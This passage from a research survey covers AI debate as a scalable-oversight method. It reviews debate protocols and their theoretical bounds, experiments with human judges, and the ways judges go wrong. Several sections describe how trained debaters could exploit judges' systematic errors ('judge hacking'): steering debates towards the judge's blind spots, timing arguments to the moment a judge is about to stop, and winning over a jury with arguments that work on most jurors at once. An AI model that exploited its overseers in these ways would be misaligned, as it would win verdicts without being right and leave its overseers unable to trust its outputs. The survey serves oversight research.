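The stability requirement excludes much of what made the original problem hard. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but said she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. The honest arguments in those examples depended on many steps that all had to be right. Under the corrected definition, an argument with q such steps has ρ = q, so the protocol is no more efficient than searching through all of them. Barnes also mentioned unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing translated examples. Such a model may translate a sentence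 correctly without having any compact, stable argument for the translation.

Brown-Cohen and Irving expect stable arguments to exist where many independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but they don't know whether a judge can tell that the pieces are independent. The 2026 version of the paper suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, and leave claims that rest on a body of imperfect evidence to the estimator.

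There is little experimental evidence on any of this. Irving wrote in the same discussion that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models under prover-estimator rules, using models with one to eight billion parameters and questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives of the game and the way models learn. However, their prover often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, so the failure may be due more to the models' small size than to the protocol. They also did not test whether the protocol stops obfuscation, since the models failed to learn even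 without an obfuscating opponent.

### Penalising fragile arguments

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in 2026 for the same class of problems, in which Bob no longer estimates anything. He either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her sub-claims at random for further debate.

In their example, Alice, the AI agent carrying out a social science project, says that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the papers in the field are correct and support the assumption. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the assumption fails this test, at most half of the papers qualify, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list. That is at least a quarter of the list, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie by drawing one paper from it at random.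 If he draws sixteen, with replacement, she escapes at most about 1% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. One wrong paper is enough to overturn her majority. Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with a random draw, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain. Li and colleagues only require him to point out how fragile the claim is, and Alice then loses even if she is right.

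The measure of fragility is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of sub-claims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, which may be zero but not negative, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that achieves this:

sensitivity = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every critical set.

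If Alice lists 66 of 99 papers, 17 of them must be wrong for her to lose her majority. Bob can therefore give each listed paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If she lists only 50, a single error is enough, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob then draws a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. When Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a critical set with a total weight of at least 1, so his chance of drawing one of them is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

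The full debate runs as follows.

1. Everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, a limit ρ on sensitivity and a number of levels d. Alice gives her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into q sub-claims and answers each. Her answers must lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, or she loses.
3. Bob works out the sensitivity. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws a sub-claim, and the debate moves down a level and repeats steps 2 and 3 on it.
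5. After d levels, the human judge decides whether Alice's last answer is right.

A debate catches a liar if the random draw lands on a false sub-claim at every level. Each draw does so with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so a single debate catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels (d = 3) and a sensitivity of 4 (ρ = 4), that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice who can keep her argument within the limit never loses, so one defeat is enough to reject an answer, and about 300 debates catch a liar 99% of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each step, examining every claim at the bottom of the argument would instead mean checking 99³, or 970,299, claims.

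| Alice's argument at each of three levels | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers support the claim | 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps must be right | 99 | 970,299 |

Bob only has to understand how Alice's sub-claims fit together. He doesn't need to be able to find out which of them are false. In the 2018 debates, by contrast, the honest debater had to identify the false part, and an obfuscated argument made that impossible.

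### Which guarantee is stronger

The two protocols that depend on robust arguments cover the same problems but give different guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, Alice first chooses a strategy, and Bob then chooses his best reply to it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a good reply to every strategy of Alice's, but the reply depends on her strategy. If she learns a new way to lie, the version of Bob that caught her before may fail to catch her again. They therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

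In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Bob follows the same sampling rule against every opponent, so he does not have to adapt when Alice's play changes. Li and colleagues say that training towards this kind of equilibrium is much more stable in practice, but their paper contains no training experiments.

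The protocols also differ in which questions the guarantee covers. Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee, so after successful training Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. If she gets 99% of a thousand questions right, the ten wrong answers could all concern the same drug, and the theorem would still hold. The newer protocol has a worst-case guarantee, so if Alice's answer to any question is false, Bob catches her with at least the stated probability. The difference matters most for rare questions with serious consequences, which hardly affect an average.

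### What a black-box judge rules out

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose, in the example of the 50 papers, that Bob and the judge together can look into only ten. However they choose, at least one paper has a 20% chance or less of being examined. If Alice is wrong about that paper, her claim is false, and they will miss the error at least 80% of the time.

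The same reasoning extends to an argument with d levels. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, the conclusion can always be false in some way that m questions have at most an m/ρᵈ chance of revealing. To be right 90% of the time when ρ is 4 and d is 3, Bob and the judge must ask at least 52 questions, even if Bob is perfectly honest and they can both see the entire argument from the start. The bound applies to each argument separately, so a fragile argument still takes many questions to check even if most arguments on the same subject are robust.

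The count includes questions Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same argument with one real human judgement, but only because Bob has first worked through up to qᵈ steps on his own.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so an answer to one question reveals nothing about how people reached it or how they would answer another. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate makes this assumption, and debate can't handle fragile arguments efficiently without relaxing it. The assumption also matters in complexity theory, where a theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The theorem's proof uses the details of the computation, and the theorem fails if the computation consults a black box. Using the same methods on human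 judgement would require reading the "code" that produces it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols that rely on weaker assumptions and use one prover with no opponent. One protocol works when the result would stay the same even if the judge answered a small fraction of the questions wrongly. This is a special case of low sensitivity, so Li and colleagues' bound still applies. Another assumes that the judge's answers follow an algebraic formula of low degree, so that answers to some questions constrain the answers to others. The bound does not cover that case, because the judge is no longer a black box. People's judgements are unlikely to follow such a formula, but they do have some regularities, and a protocol that used these might be able to check arguments that sampling cannot.

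## People judging debates between models

In the theoretical protocols, a person settles one small claim and accepts everything that nobody has challenged. Most experiments with human judges have used a simpler setup, where two models argue for a few rounds and a person reads the whole exchange and picks one of two answers. These experiments can test whether people who don't know an answer find it by reading a debate between models, but not whether a large argument can be narrowed to one checkable step.

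### Questions about a hidden story

Before 2024, experiments with human judges had found an advantage for debate only when the debaters were also people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found one when the debaters were models. They used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long, which only the debaters could read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds, one for the right answer and one for the most tempting wrong answer. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the judges knew to trust only those. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had the model write sixteen versions of each argument and used another copy to choose the most convincing.

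Khan and colleagues selected the 21 judges from 30 recruits for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. The judges practised on earlier batches of questions for five weeks. In the final test, they gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. In a separate experiment, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. People who could read the stories had scored 89% on similar questions in earlier work, though Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on the questions chosen for this study.

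Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript. When judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly. In 67% of these cases, the debater had picked poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more or less accurate. They ran a tournament between 20 versions of four language models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it defended the right answer, so the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. With a single consultant, accuracy fell as the consultant's skill rose. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on the earlier New York University experiments, qualifies the result for consultants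 by pointing out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made it too easy to exploit. In later work with a better-calibrated judge, he and his colleagues still found that stronger debaters led to higher accuracy.

There is less evidence from human judges on this point. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker models, and the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4 Turbo. But their accuracy was almost the same for both weaker models, even though the tournament had placed the two far apart. A model's skill at persuading another model may therefore be a poor guide to its skill at persuading people.

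### COVID-19 claims and people with opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds, whereas judges have no opinion to defend about a story they have never read. After surveying 650 people in the United States about COVID-19, the researchers recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

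Each judge first said whether a claim was true. They then either read arguments from two GPT-4o debaters and questioned them over three rounds, or questioned a single GPT-4o consultant. Afterward, they judged the claim again. The models could cite web pages that the researchers had collected for both sides, including pages of misinformation, but the judges could not open them.

Judges' average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies, leaving debate 10 points ahead. Mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 55.9% after consultancy, a gap of 15.2 points. Among sceptics the gap was only 4.7 points (69.0% against 64.3%), which could easily be due to chance.

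Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The groups differed under consultancy, where mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptics gained five. The two groups had started the debates at almost the same accuracy, 64% and 62%, so their general views evidently made little difference to how they judged particular claims. For example, someone who thinks masks are useless can still suppose that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of stubborn belief than the recruitment of sceptics suggests.

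The consultancies took place before the debates. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from having better and more practised judges.

### Unfamiliar science with no hidden text

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a study in which the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Of the 507 participants, 261 judged alone and the rest in groups. Each person saw a single debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from one case to the next. The researchers wrote ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know well, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules).

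Every topic had a general pair of statements, one true and one false, and every question had a more specific pair. For supersonic flight, the general statements were that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. In one specific pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges had no verified quotations and were told not to look anything up.

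Carro and colleagues tried to recruit equal numbers of judges who believed the true general statement and judges who believed the false one. Where one group was too large, they removed some of its responses at random. Without this balance, a high score after a debate could mean only that most judges already knew the subject. They also needed enough people on each side to count changes of mind in both directions.

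The debate group was well balanced, with 47 people who held the true general belief and 45 who held the false one, but the consultancy group was less so, with 48 and 32. The groups also differed in their answers to the specific questions before the sessions, when 41.3% of the debate group and 51.3% of the consultancy group chose the right statement.

After the debate, accuracy rose significantly to 57.6% (p = .028). After consultancy, it fell to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 changed from a wrong answer to the right one and four changed from the right answer to a wrong one. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

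Since the debate group began with more mistaken people, it had more room to improve. A fairer comparison looks separately at those who started out wrong and those who started out right:

| Change of mind | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancies corrected mistaken people at least as often as debates did. Debate's advantage was that people seldom abandoned a correct answer. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in their mainstream judges, who abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. An opponent seems to help most by protecting people from persuasive falsehoods.

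Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate group.

### How reliable is 57.6%?

The rise in the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was significant, but judges like these might still do no better after a debate than by tossing a coin. The final score means that 53 of 92 people were right, and with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

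The low starting point accounts for part of this. A group that began at 50% accuracy and changed its mind at the same rates as these judges would have finished at about 62%. The size of the gain is also uncertain. People in the study's group arms also gave a verdict after the debate and before any discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one arm and four in the other, but neither change was significant.

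The two kinds of judge also differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. Among people who held the true general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Among those who held the false one, it rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong answer. Collecting more verdicts from people who held the false belief would not help, since a larger majority would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

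Better preparation for the judges might raise these numbers. Carro and colleagues' judges were online participants who read about 600 words once, while Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice. Nobody has yet tested trained judges on the questions about unfamiliar science.

### Carrying a correction over to another question

In another arm, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for instance, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the second question easier.

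Of these judges, 58.4% answered the second question correctly, which is not significantly above chance. They had scored 50.6% on the first question before the debate, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure improvement, because the questions differ and one may be easier. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% scored by judges who answered the question they had heard debated. But the data are consistent with judges who answered a different question doing anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better than those who answered the same one, and a 13-point shortfall would cancel most of the 16-point gain.

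The debaters also had instructions to argue in line with the general statement on their side. In a debate about the 1970s ban, they therefore brought up Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which nearly answers the question about the accident. A clear gain in this arm would have shown that people can apply a fact they have just learned, not that debate makes them better judges of a subject.

### How much the hidden information explains

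The three experiments gave judges evidence of very different quality.

| Experiment | Evidence available to the judge | Without or before debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations the judge could not open | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | The debaters' word | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

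Across the experiments in the table, accuracy after debate falls as the evidence gets harder to check. The experiments also differ in their questions, models and judges, so the table cannot show that the evidence caused the difference. Khan and colleagues' results give a better reason to think it mattered. Of the judges who replied when asked how they decided, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When a model was the judge, accuracy fell if the quotations were removed and rose if the arguments were removed, since ordinary prose gave the dishonest side more room to mislead.

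Much of the 28-point gain over the 60% baseline therefore probably came from letting judges see the right parts of the story. The opponent still helped with this, because a consultant who defends a wrong answer can leave out the passage that would refute it, while an opposing debater has a strong incentive to quote it. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. The figure was 52% in the earlier consultancies run by Michael and colleagues.

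Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can offer verified evidence. They note that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Carro and colleagues' debaters had this freedom, which makes their positive result more surprising. But their experiment also had an information gap. Claude Opus 4.5 had probably seen the relevant facts in training, most of the judges had not come across them, and a short search could have settled many of the questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are hard only because their content is unfamiliar, and that none needs a long chain of reasoning. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

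All three experiments tested whether people can pick out the truth when models have facts that the people lack. Scalable oversight also has to work when the judge has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning. The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who found mixed results with model judges when the debaters and judges could see the same material.

### An adviser who has to lie half the time

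A consultant defends a wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a more ordinary situation, in which a person decides whether to accept a model's own answer. If the model is usually right, trusting it works much better than it does in these experiments.

By the counts Rahman and colleagues report, judges reached the right answer in about 84% of consultancies when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood, compared with 70% of debates. On these figures, consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had defended the truth about 70% of the time, and would have beaten it if the consultant had done so more often.

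This estimate is rough because it assumes that judges would respond to a mostly reliable adviser as they did to one who was wrong half the time. It also assumes that the adviser's mistakes fall on questions of average difficulty. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did worse when a consultant chose to defend a wrong answer than when it was assigned one. They suspect that a consultant's genuine mistakes fall on harder questions, where the judge also finds them harder to spot.

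Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied human judges in a situation closer to the ordinary one. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants just talked to it, while the other half first read its arguments for both answers.

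On their own, the participants were right 55% of the time. After talking to the chatbot, they were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had read arguments for both sides. Accepting the chatbot's answer every time would have given 75%. Arguments for both sides helped when the chatbot was wrong, but they also made people less likely to follow it in general, even though it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit distinguishable from chance.

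Their participants read two opposing arguments but no replies, so this was not a full debate. The three debate experiments lack a comparison with this format. A judge in a debate hears both sides and their replies to each other, while a judge in a consultancy hears only one side, so either the second side or the replies could explain debate's lead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects for model judges by adding double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two sides never respond to each other. Any further gain from debate then has to come from rebuttal. Without the same comparison for people, it remains possible that they would judge as well from two short opposing essays as from a debate.

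### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Developers who use debate to label training data can discard the verdicts the judge was unsure about, which leaves them with fewer but more accurate labels. "Coverage" is researchers' term for the share of verdicts that remain.

Filtering verdicts by confidence worked well in Khan and colleagues' debates. When they kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, which were 65% of the total, accuracy reached 94%. The judges tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified, so high confidence was a strong sign that a verdict was correct.

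Carro and colleagues also filtered verdicts by confidence, pooling those from the debate and group arms. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts and 74.0% at a confidence threshold of 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, so a quarter of the most confident verdicts were still wrong. That threshold kept 27.6% of the verdicts, and the ones it discarded were right about 56% of the time.

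The method depends on judges becoming more confident for good reasons, and in consultancy they can become more confident without them. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, though less so after debate, and they were most overconfident when they reported confidence above 80%. A developer would have to choose a confidence threshold using questions with known answers, then apply it to questions without known answers, where the same confidence may correspond to a different level of accuracy. The questions discarded for low confidence are also likely to include many of the hardest ones, for which a developer most needs reliable labels.

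## How human judges go wrong, and how debaters could exploit it

A judge's accuracy is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Patterns matter once developers train debaters on the verdicts, because a debater that has received enough of them can learn which kinds of question the judge tends to get wrong. It can't learn to predict random errors, such as a misread word.

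### Two judges who are right 90% of the time

Suppose one judge has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong. A second judge gets every question about percentages wrong and every other question right. If a tenth of the questions on a test are about percentages, both judges will score about 90%.

Adding judges helps only when their errors are like the first judge's. If three such judges vote independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, or 0.9% with five judges. Three judges like the second all make the same mistakes, so their majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

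*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives an example of errors that average out. Three people assessed the work of AI coding agents, and one of them was wrong in 23.77% of their judgements about one agent. A majority vote corrected most of the group's errors. However, the evaluators identified their errors by discussing their disagreements, so they could easily have missed a mistake that all three shared.

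The difference between the two judges grows when a debater can choose what the judge decides. Suppose an honest case has 20 sub-claims and a dishonest opponent picks one to dispute. With the first judge, the opponent wins 10% of the time, whichever sub-claim it picks. With the second, it can win every time by disputing a sub-claim that involves a percentage, if there is one. If each sub-claim independently has a 10% chance of involving a percentage, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

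Training widens the gap. The first judge's verdicts are noisy, but the honest debater still wins 90% of the time, so a debater trained on them can learn to be honest. The second judge's verdicts reward a debater for lying about percentages and for bringing them into as many debates as possible.

Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors rather than by being right. Kenton and colleagues found a similar effect in training runs without an opponent, where the model judge's reward rose while accuracy fell. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), AI-written safety research would face the same pressure, and optimisation would leave mainly the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch.

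### What the theory assumes about people

Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sets out the assumptions that debate makes about its judges. In theory, a debate is a shortcut for a much longer procedure in which people would answer every question that bears on the matter. The theory assumes that this procedure would give a safe answer but would be impractical to carry out.

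The assumption of a safe answer covers both random and systematic errors. The procedure must include enough questions for random errors to average out, and where people are systematically wrong, it must reach the answer through other questions. Irving calls this a lot to ask. His weaker assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of the questions drawn from some distribution, though nobody knows which ones.

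He then changes the rules so that an honest argument has to survive such errors. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all the questions. Whenever the debate consults a person on a marked question, Bob can replace the person's answer with his own. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if some argument for her claim holds up despite errors in any set of that size.

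For example, Alice might argue that a medicine is safe, with ε set at 1%. If her whole case depends on how people read one type of chart, and questions about such charts make up less than 1% of the total, Bob marks them all and wins. If patient records independently support the same conclusion, he also has to mark the questions about those records, which may take him over the 1% limit.

Bob's full list of marked questions would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests taking a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question as it comes up. A random sample would show whether Cliff marks too many. Irving admits that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

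It is less clear which questions the 1% should refer to. People might be wrong about 1,000 of every million questions they normally meet, an error rate of 0.1%. Debaters who learned which 1,000 could steer every debate towards them, and the judge would then always be wrong. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters put to the judge, but they still have to assume that people answer those questions correctly.

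In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. He also suggested that the questions relevant to a narrow subject might add up to less than ε. Bob could then mark all of them, and Alice would lose even if she was right. Irving replied to the first point that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. He said developers could also raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It would set ε near the highest value at which debate is still useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

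### Why a mixed jury might be harder to exploit

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to judge hacking in a 2026 paper. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, judges' systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk. The argument depends on the jurors having different weaknesses. If one juror is always wrong about percentages and another about dates, a debater who exploits one of these weaknesses wins only one vote.

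This could help a lot in the earlier example. If each juror is always wrong on a tenth of all questions, independently of the other jurors, a majority vote fails only on questions where most jurors are wrong.

| Jury | Questions the majority always gets wrong | Chance that a case with 20 sub-claims includes one |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, or any number with the same weakness | 10% | 88% |
| Three jurors with independent weaknesses | 2.8% | 43% |
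| Five jurors with independent weaknesses | 0.9% | 16% |

A jury of three makes about as few errors as three random judges would, but a debater can still search for questions the jury gets wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore want to know how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, and not only on average. Carro and colleagues' tests of juries do not measure this, because their debaters argued fixed statements and were not trained against the jurors.

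Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for large juries. If jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, but it becomes almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that the standard theory assumes independent evidence and ignores the possibility that someone has captured the judges. It discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Under such a rule, unanimity is a warning that the judges may be responding to something other than the evidence. A debater trained on a jury's verdicts could produce this kind of agreement, since it would learn which arguments work on most of the jurors at once.

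### Research on judges since 2019

Irving and Amanda Askell called for this kind of research in a 2019 essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that whether debate works depends partly on human reasoning and biases, which machine learning researchers have little training in studying. They proposed experiments in which people would play both the debaters and the judge, so researchers would not have to wait for more capable models.

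The call led to OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles, which Barnes and colleagues ran later that year. Later experiments measured how often judges were right, but researchers have paid less attention to why judges go wrong. Recchia and colleagues found little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) calls the cognitive and social side of human supervision "strikingly under-examined".

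Funding for such work has grown. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million led by the UK AI Security Institute, published a list of research questions in 2025. One is whether raters judge better after discussion with each other or with extra time to think. The fund also asks researchers to test prover-estimator debate with people and to check whether cross-examination helps human judges, as OpenAI's experiments had suggested.

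### Prior belief

Most of Carro and colleagues' participants who started with a false belief about the topic still chose the wrong answer after a debate. The experiment also provides weak evidence that firmly held beliefs are harder to correct. Judges who were less confident beforehand gained about four percentage points more from the debate than confident ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

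Carro and colleagues expected judges to have weak beliefs about the study's unfamiliar topics, and they did not tell the debaters what each judge believed. A trained debater would not need this information, because it would learn from many judges' verdicts which misconceptions are common.

### Deference to a model that is usually right

A judge can also go wrong by trusting a model because of its record of being right. Deferring to such a model looks like good judgement until it makes a mistake. Consultancy experiments are a poor test of this error because the consultant has no such record.

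Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of people deferring to the chatbot in data from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiments, where people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and accepting the model's answer when you don't.

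This strategy can produce good scores with no real oversight. A person might know the answers to 40 of 100 questions, while a model is right on three quarters of those 40 and three quarters of the other 60. By answering the 40 and accepting the model's answers to the rest, the person gets 85 right, ten more than the model alone. But the person catches none of the model's 15 mistakes on the 60 questions where they needed help. Once the model can also answer the 40 correctly, the person no longer improves the score.

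In their main experiment, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions for checking. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects as in the chatbot experiment, over several weeks. The participants saw GPT-4's detailed answer to each question and could check it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that could help them judge whether its argument was correct.

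The list produced no overall improvement. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

A full debate might make judges defer less to the model if they don't know which side it would take on its own. Assigning sides at random hides this in experiments, but a person using a real system may have seen the model's answer before the debate starts. That person could then accept an occasional false answer because the model is reliable on ordinary questions.

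People don't always defer to machines, however. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Judges often overrode its recommendations, and it had at most a modest effect on their decisions. But these judges had professional experience and information that the software lacked, and a layperson judging a debate about surgery has neither.

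### Length, order and attention

Non-experts often judge an expert by tone, confidence and crispness. The Alignment Project suggests that similar signals might help people judge models. But a debater rewarded for winning can learn to sound competent without being right, and the signals then stop being useful.

There is little direct evidence on how length and fluency affect people who judge AI debates. Carro and colleagues limited every turn and matched the true and false statements for length and detail. This kept length from distorting their results, but it also meant they could not measure its effect. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an ongoing project, tests the question more directly by giving the same advantage first to one side of a debate and then to the other, and checking whether the winner changes.

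Bias from the order of the arguments is easier to deal with. Carro and colleagues prepared two versions of each debate, with the arguments in opposite orders. If developers choose the order at random in training, a judge who favours the second speaker will still make mistakes, but they will be random rather than systematic, so neither debater can exploit the preference.

Judges also make mistakes by stopping too soon, which Michael and colleagues identified as a central cause of wrong verdicts in their debates. Some judges changed their minds and ended the debate before the other side could reply. A trained debater could learn to save its most striking argument until the judge seemed ready to stop. Requiring a final reply from the other side would remove most of this advantage.

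Inattention may be a particular problem for debate because the judge has more to follow. Khan and colleagues attributed a larger share of wrong verdicts in debates than in consultancies to misreading or missed evidence. Fatigue could make this worse, but the best-known evidence is doubtful and comes from a study outside AI, in which legal judges appeared to become harsher the longer they went without a meal break. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) warns against using this "hungry judge" effect to argue for AI in the courts. A tired judge's mistakes may also be mostly random, unless a debater learns to wear the judge down with long or confusing arguments.

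### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training judges has produced the most encouraging results of any remedy, but researchers have not isolated its effect. Khan and colleagues' practised judges did very well, but they were also carefully selected and had verified quotations, so practice may explain only part of their success. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had plenty of time and higher pay than the participants in an earlier experiment, yet doing research still made them more confident in wrong answers. Effort alone therefore seems unlikely to prevent this kind of error.

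Another option is to show judges how often they are right at each level of confidence, so they can adjust. But this can leave a systematic error uncorrected. The judge who is always wrong about percentages could report 90% confidence in every verdict, be right 90% of the time, and so be perfectly calibrated on average. To reveal the error, the feedback would have to cover each kind of question separately, and someone would first have to suspect that percentages were the problem. The same difficulty limits the Alignment Project's suggestion of giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters.

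Developers could also restrict debates to questions that people judge reliably. Testing judges on ordinary questions would not be enough to establish this, because trained debaters may seek out unusual ones. A better test would have a team of experts examine at length a sample of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers would need to repeat the test as training continued, since debaters may find new weaknesses. Even if repeated, the test could reveal only errors that more time and expertise can correct.

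Finally, judges could abstain when they are unsure. Discarding low-confidence verdicts raised accuracy in experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, but those debaters had no training against the rule. A losing debater can gain by confusing the judge if an abstention counts as a draw, and can still avoid a loss if developers discard the debate. Abstention also doesn't help when a judge is confidently wrong, and a debater trained to win has an incentive to look for those cases.

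## A weaker model in the judge's seat

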